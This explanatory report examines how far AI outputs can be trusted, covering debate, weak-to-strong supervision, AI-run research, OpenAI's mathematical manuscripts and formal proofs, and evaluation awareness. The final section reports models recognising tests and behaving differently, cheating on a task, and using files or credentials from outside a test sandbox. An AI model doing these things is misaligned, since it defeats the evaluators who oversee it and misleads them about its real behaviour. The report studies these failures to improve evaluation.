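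A weakness of the comparison with consultancy is that the consultant in these experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, while a model good enough to use would probably be wrong less often. Suppose a judge accepts a consultant's answer 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 40 per cent of the time when it is wrong, and picks the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a debate.

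| Method | Accuracy if the model is wrong half the time | Accuracy if it is wrong one time in ten | Share of wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 50 per cent | 90 per cent | None |
| Consultancy | 75 per cent | 87 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Debate | 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |

Debate catches the most wrong answers in both the experiment and ordinary use, but overall it looks like the best method in the experiment and the worst in ordinary use. An agency should prefer debate if acting on a wrong answer could start a war, but perhaps not if most of the answers the judge rejected would be correct.

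Newer results are less encouraging when the gap in ability is large. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other contests between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. At a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, where the stronger side would normally win about ten times in eleven, oversight succeeded 52 per cent of the time in debate and less than 14 per cent in the others. Success rates in all four contests fell as the overseen system grew stronger, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also notes.

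That paper tests whether a weak judge gives better ratings for training a stronger model after a debate than after consultancy or reading the answer alone, and its title states the result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives more reason to doubt AI judges. Its experiments involved 507 people, and more than 40 further runs used language models as judges. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries that required specialist knowledge. People's judgments improved after debate, especially when they had been less confident. Weaker models showed no comparable gain in most settings, and the effect on them ranged from significant improvement to lower accuracy.

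The two papers used different tasks, so both could be right. Ten discoveries are a small sample of topics, no matter how many people judge them. An agency should test an AI judge on seeded questions from its own field before using it.

### Training on weaker supervision

A developer can also train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers and hope that it learns the task without learning the mistakes. This can work because the strong model may already have most of the relevant knowledge. Suppose a supervisor labels photographs of crates as "missile parts" or "pumps" and mislabels 20 per cent of them at random. The real difference between the two still fits the labels better than any other simple rule, so a model that can already tell them apart can learn to label by that difference. But if the supervisor calls every long metal part a missile part, the model will probably learn to do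 the same.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea in 2023, using a small model as the supervisor and a larger one as the student. They measured how much of the gap between the two the student recovered:

Share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60 per cent, the student's is 72 per cent and the ceiling is 84 per cent, the student has recovered 12 of the 24 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or half the gap. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, a much older system. When the training method encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers, it performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Students recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers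 people would prefer, a task closer to how developers use human supervision.

The researchers could calculate these figures only because they had the correct answers. They also warned that the comparison with human supervisors is imperfect. A future model might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because it has learned from so much human writing.

In a later experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026), AI agents looked for better ways to train strong models on weak supervision. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents outperformed human researchers who had worked on the problem for a limited time. But the agents received an automatic score for each trained model, so the experiment shows that agents can improve such methods when someone has the answers. The method they find may work better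 on the scored questions than on the unscored ones.

### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that no automatic scorer can mark. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works with tables could detect a change in the kind of data it receives. The papers' authors could judge the answers in detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

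Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The authors reviewed the resulting papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6 and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents' judgment was much worse than their engineering. In the second project, the agent tried a few ways of detecting a change from signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

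AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but listed the serious faults alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both papers were bad, and the agents' own reviewing software never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well, so this result doesn't show that the software could tell good papers from bad ones. Running it on the authors' original papers would have been an easy first test of that.

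The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review would hide the AI authorship, but reviewers can still disagree about a paper. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

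The larger limitation is that there were only two papers. The colleagues' median estimate of an agent's chance of acceptance was 30 per cent. If that was right for each paper, and the results were independent, both would still be rejected about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways when run on one of the questions, so the results are probably not specific to one model. But developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

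### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts formed 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company posed about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many came with formal proofs, which a computer can check.

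Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of OpenAI's results have formal proofs, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure of about 42 per cent of main results. OpenAI had promised to add more proofs after publication, which may explain some of the difference.

#### What a formal proof settles

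The formal proofs use Lean, a programming language that breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to check. If Lean accepts a proof without unproved gaps or extra assumptions, the theorem follows from the standard axioms of mathematics. The reader doesn't have to trust the author, and the number of earlier failed attempts doesn't matter. No intelligence source can offer a comparable way to verify its claims.

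Someone still has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the definition of "prime" mistakenly included every odd number, Lean would accept a very short proof, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The proof would be valid but would show nothing about primes. Checking the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it takes someone who understands the subject.

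A formal proof also doesn't establish that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while the original expression is 1. The model instead produced a correct proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have thought the original argument was sound.

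They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result. In September the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version. One step in the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest statement in the Lean version needs five, so the Lean version proves a weaker result at that step. Another bound differs between the two versions in both content and proof.

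Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. The Lean proof is therefore enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, if its statement of the theorem is right, but not for a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate steps.

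Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general procedure can guarantee faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language. That doesn't rule out experts checking the translation of a particular text. Quanta Magazine reports that experts found many errors in Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks, but accepted Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was about 13 million lines long.

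#### The manuscripts without formal proofs

Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an internal OpenAI audit found the problems, while Infobae reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

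Nobody had checked most of the 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals (0.4 per cent) are not an estimate of the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Outsiders could better judge the unverified proofs if they knew about the failures. Suppose, for illustration, that the model really solved 400 of the 4,000 problems. If it also produced convincing but wrong proofs for 2 per cent of the other 3,600, 72 of its 472 apparent solutions would be false, or 15 per cent. At 10 per cent, it would produce 360 false solutions, nearly half of the apparent total. Formal checking would remove these, but a reviewer who approved any proof that looked right would accept them all.

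Correct results also have to be useful. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician told a reporter that some of the texts were "AI slop" he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Lean can't show whether a result is useful, and it can't settle disputes over credit. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied.

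Later in October OpenAI said that its model had solved part of another famous problem, on the mathematical basis of Yang–Mills theory in physics. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until others can read the proof, they cannot check the claim, like a user who receives an intelligence report without its sources.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

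All these tests use questions that someone can eventually settle. An agency wants to use the results to decide how far to trust a model on questions that nobody can settle, but those may be a different kind of question. Experts can seed only questions they have managed to answer. The Lean program can check a mathematical proof, but no program can check a claim about what a foreign leader intends.

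Kirgis and colleagues provide some direct evidence that success on tasks with an automatic score may not carry over to tasks without one. Agents have beaten human experts on automatically scored AI research tasks, but the agents in this study failed when they had to choose the experiments and decide what the results meant. The tasks also differed in other ways, including length, so the lack of a score may not fully explain the failure.

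An evaluator can test part of this step with questions of increasing difficulty. She might sort seeded questions by how long an expert needs to answer them, and keep the answers to the hardest group sealed. Suppose judges working with a model are right 95 per cent of the time on questions that take an hour and 90 per cent on those that take a day. She predicts 85 per cent for questions that take a week, then unseals the answers. If the true figure is 60 per cent, she has no good reason to extend the trend to questions that experts can't answer at all. If it is 85 per cent, the trend has held for week-long questions, but it could still fail on harder ones.

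### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, even if the test questions closely resemble the real ones. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It creates the same problem as a human source who guesses which claims the agency will check.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It collected 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use, and asked each model questions such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured performance. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

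The score depends partly on how researchers measure it. Models tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, whichever model was judging, so a different mix of conversations could change the ranking. Different models also needed different questions to bring out their ability. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked, but this assumes the models answer honestly.

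Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical test on the internal activity of six models separated test prompts from real ones in all six, scoring above 70 per cent on the same measure. This method doesn't require trusting the model's answer, but a difference in internal activity doesn't mean that the model uses it.

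Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, come closer to measuring whether a model acts on the belief that it is being tested. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during an automated audit, and an AI judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. The judge gave a high score to 43 per cent of records, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

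Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and gave them tasks that they could mostly solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios, down from 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop could mean that the new model behaves better, or that it more often recognises the test.

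Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1, but its escape rate was only 3.3 per cent. Recognition therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, although the two measurements come from different tests. Anthropic says the new models' suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Some researchers think that models recognising tests is a smaller problem than it looks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues from the same year, which found that a model's saying it is being tested has little effect on what it does. Another, by Nayan and colleagues, found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But the paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the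 evaluation.

The answer may have changed with newer models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task on which they could cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 per cent of attempts without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent.

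If Fable 5.2 behaved this way generally and recognised half of its tests, an evaluator would measure a cheating rate of about 20 per cent when the rate in real use was 34 per cent. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from one artificial task. The added sentence may also have acted as a hint to behave well, which is different from a model working out for itself that it is being tested.

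Evaluators can reduce the problem by altering the model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. An agency that rents a model from a developer usually can't do this, but it can take real conversations, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. The users' requests are then real, although Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even after they replaced several messages.

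An agency can also give the model only ordinary work and then have experts check a random sample, as it would with the driver. A model might still detect which kinds of question experts can settle and answer the others less carefully.
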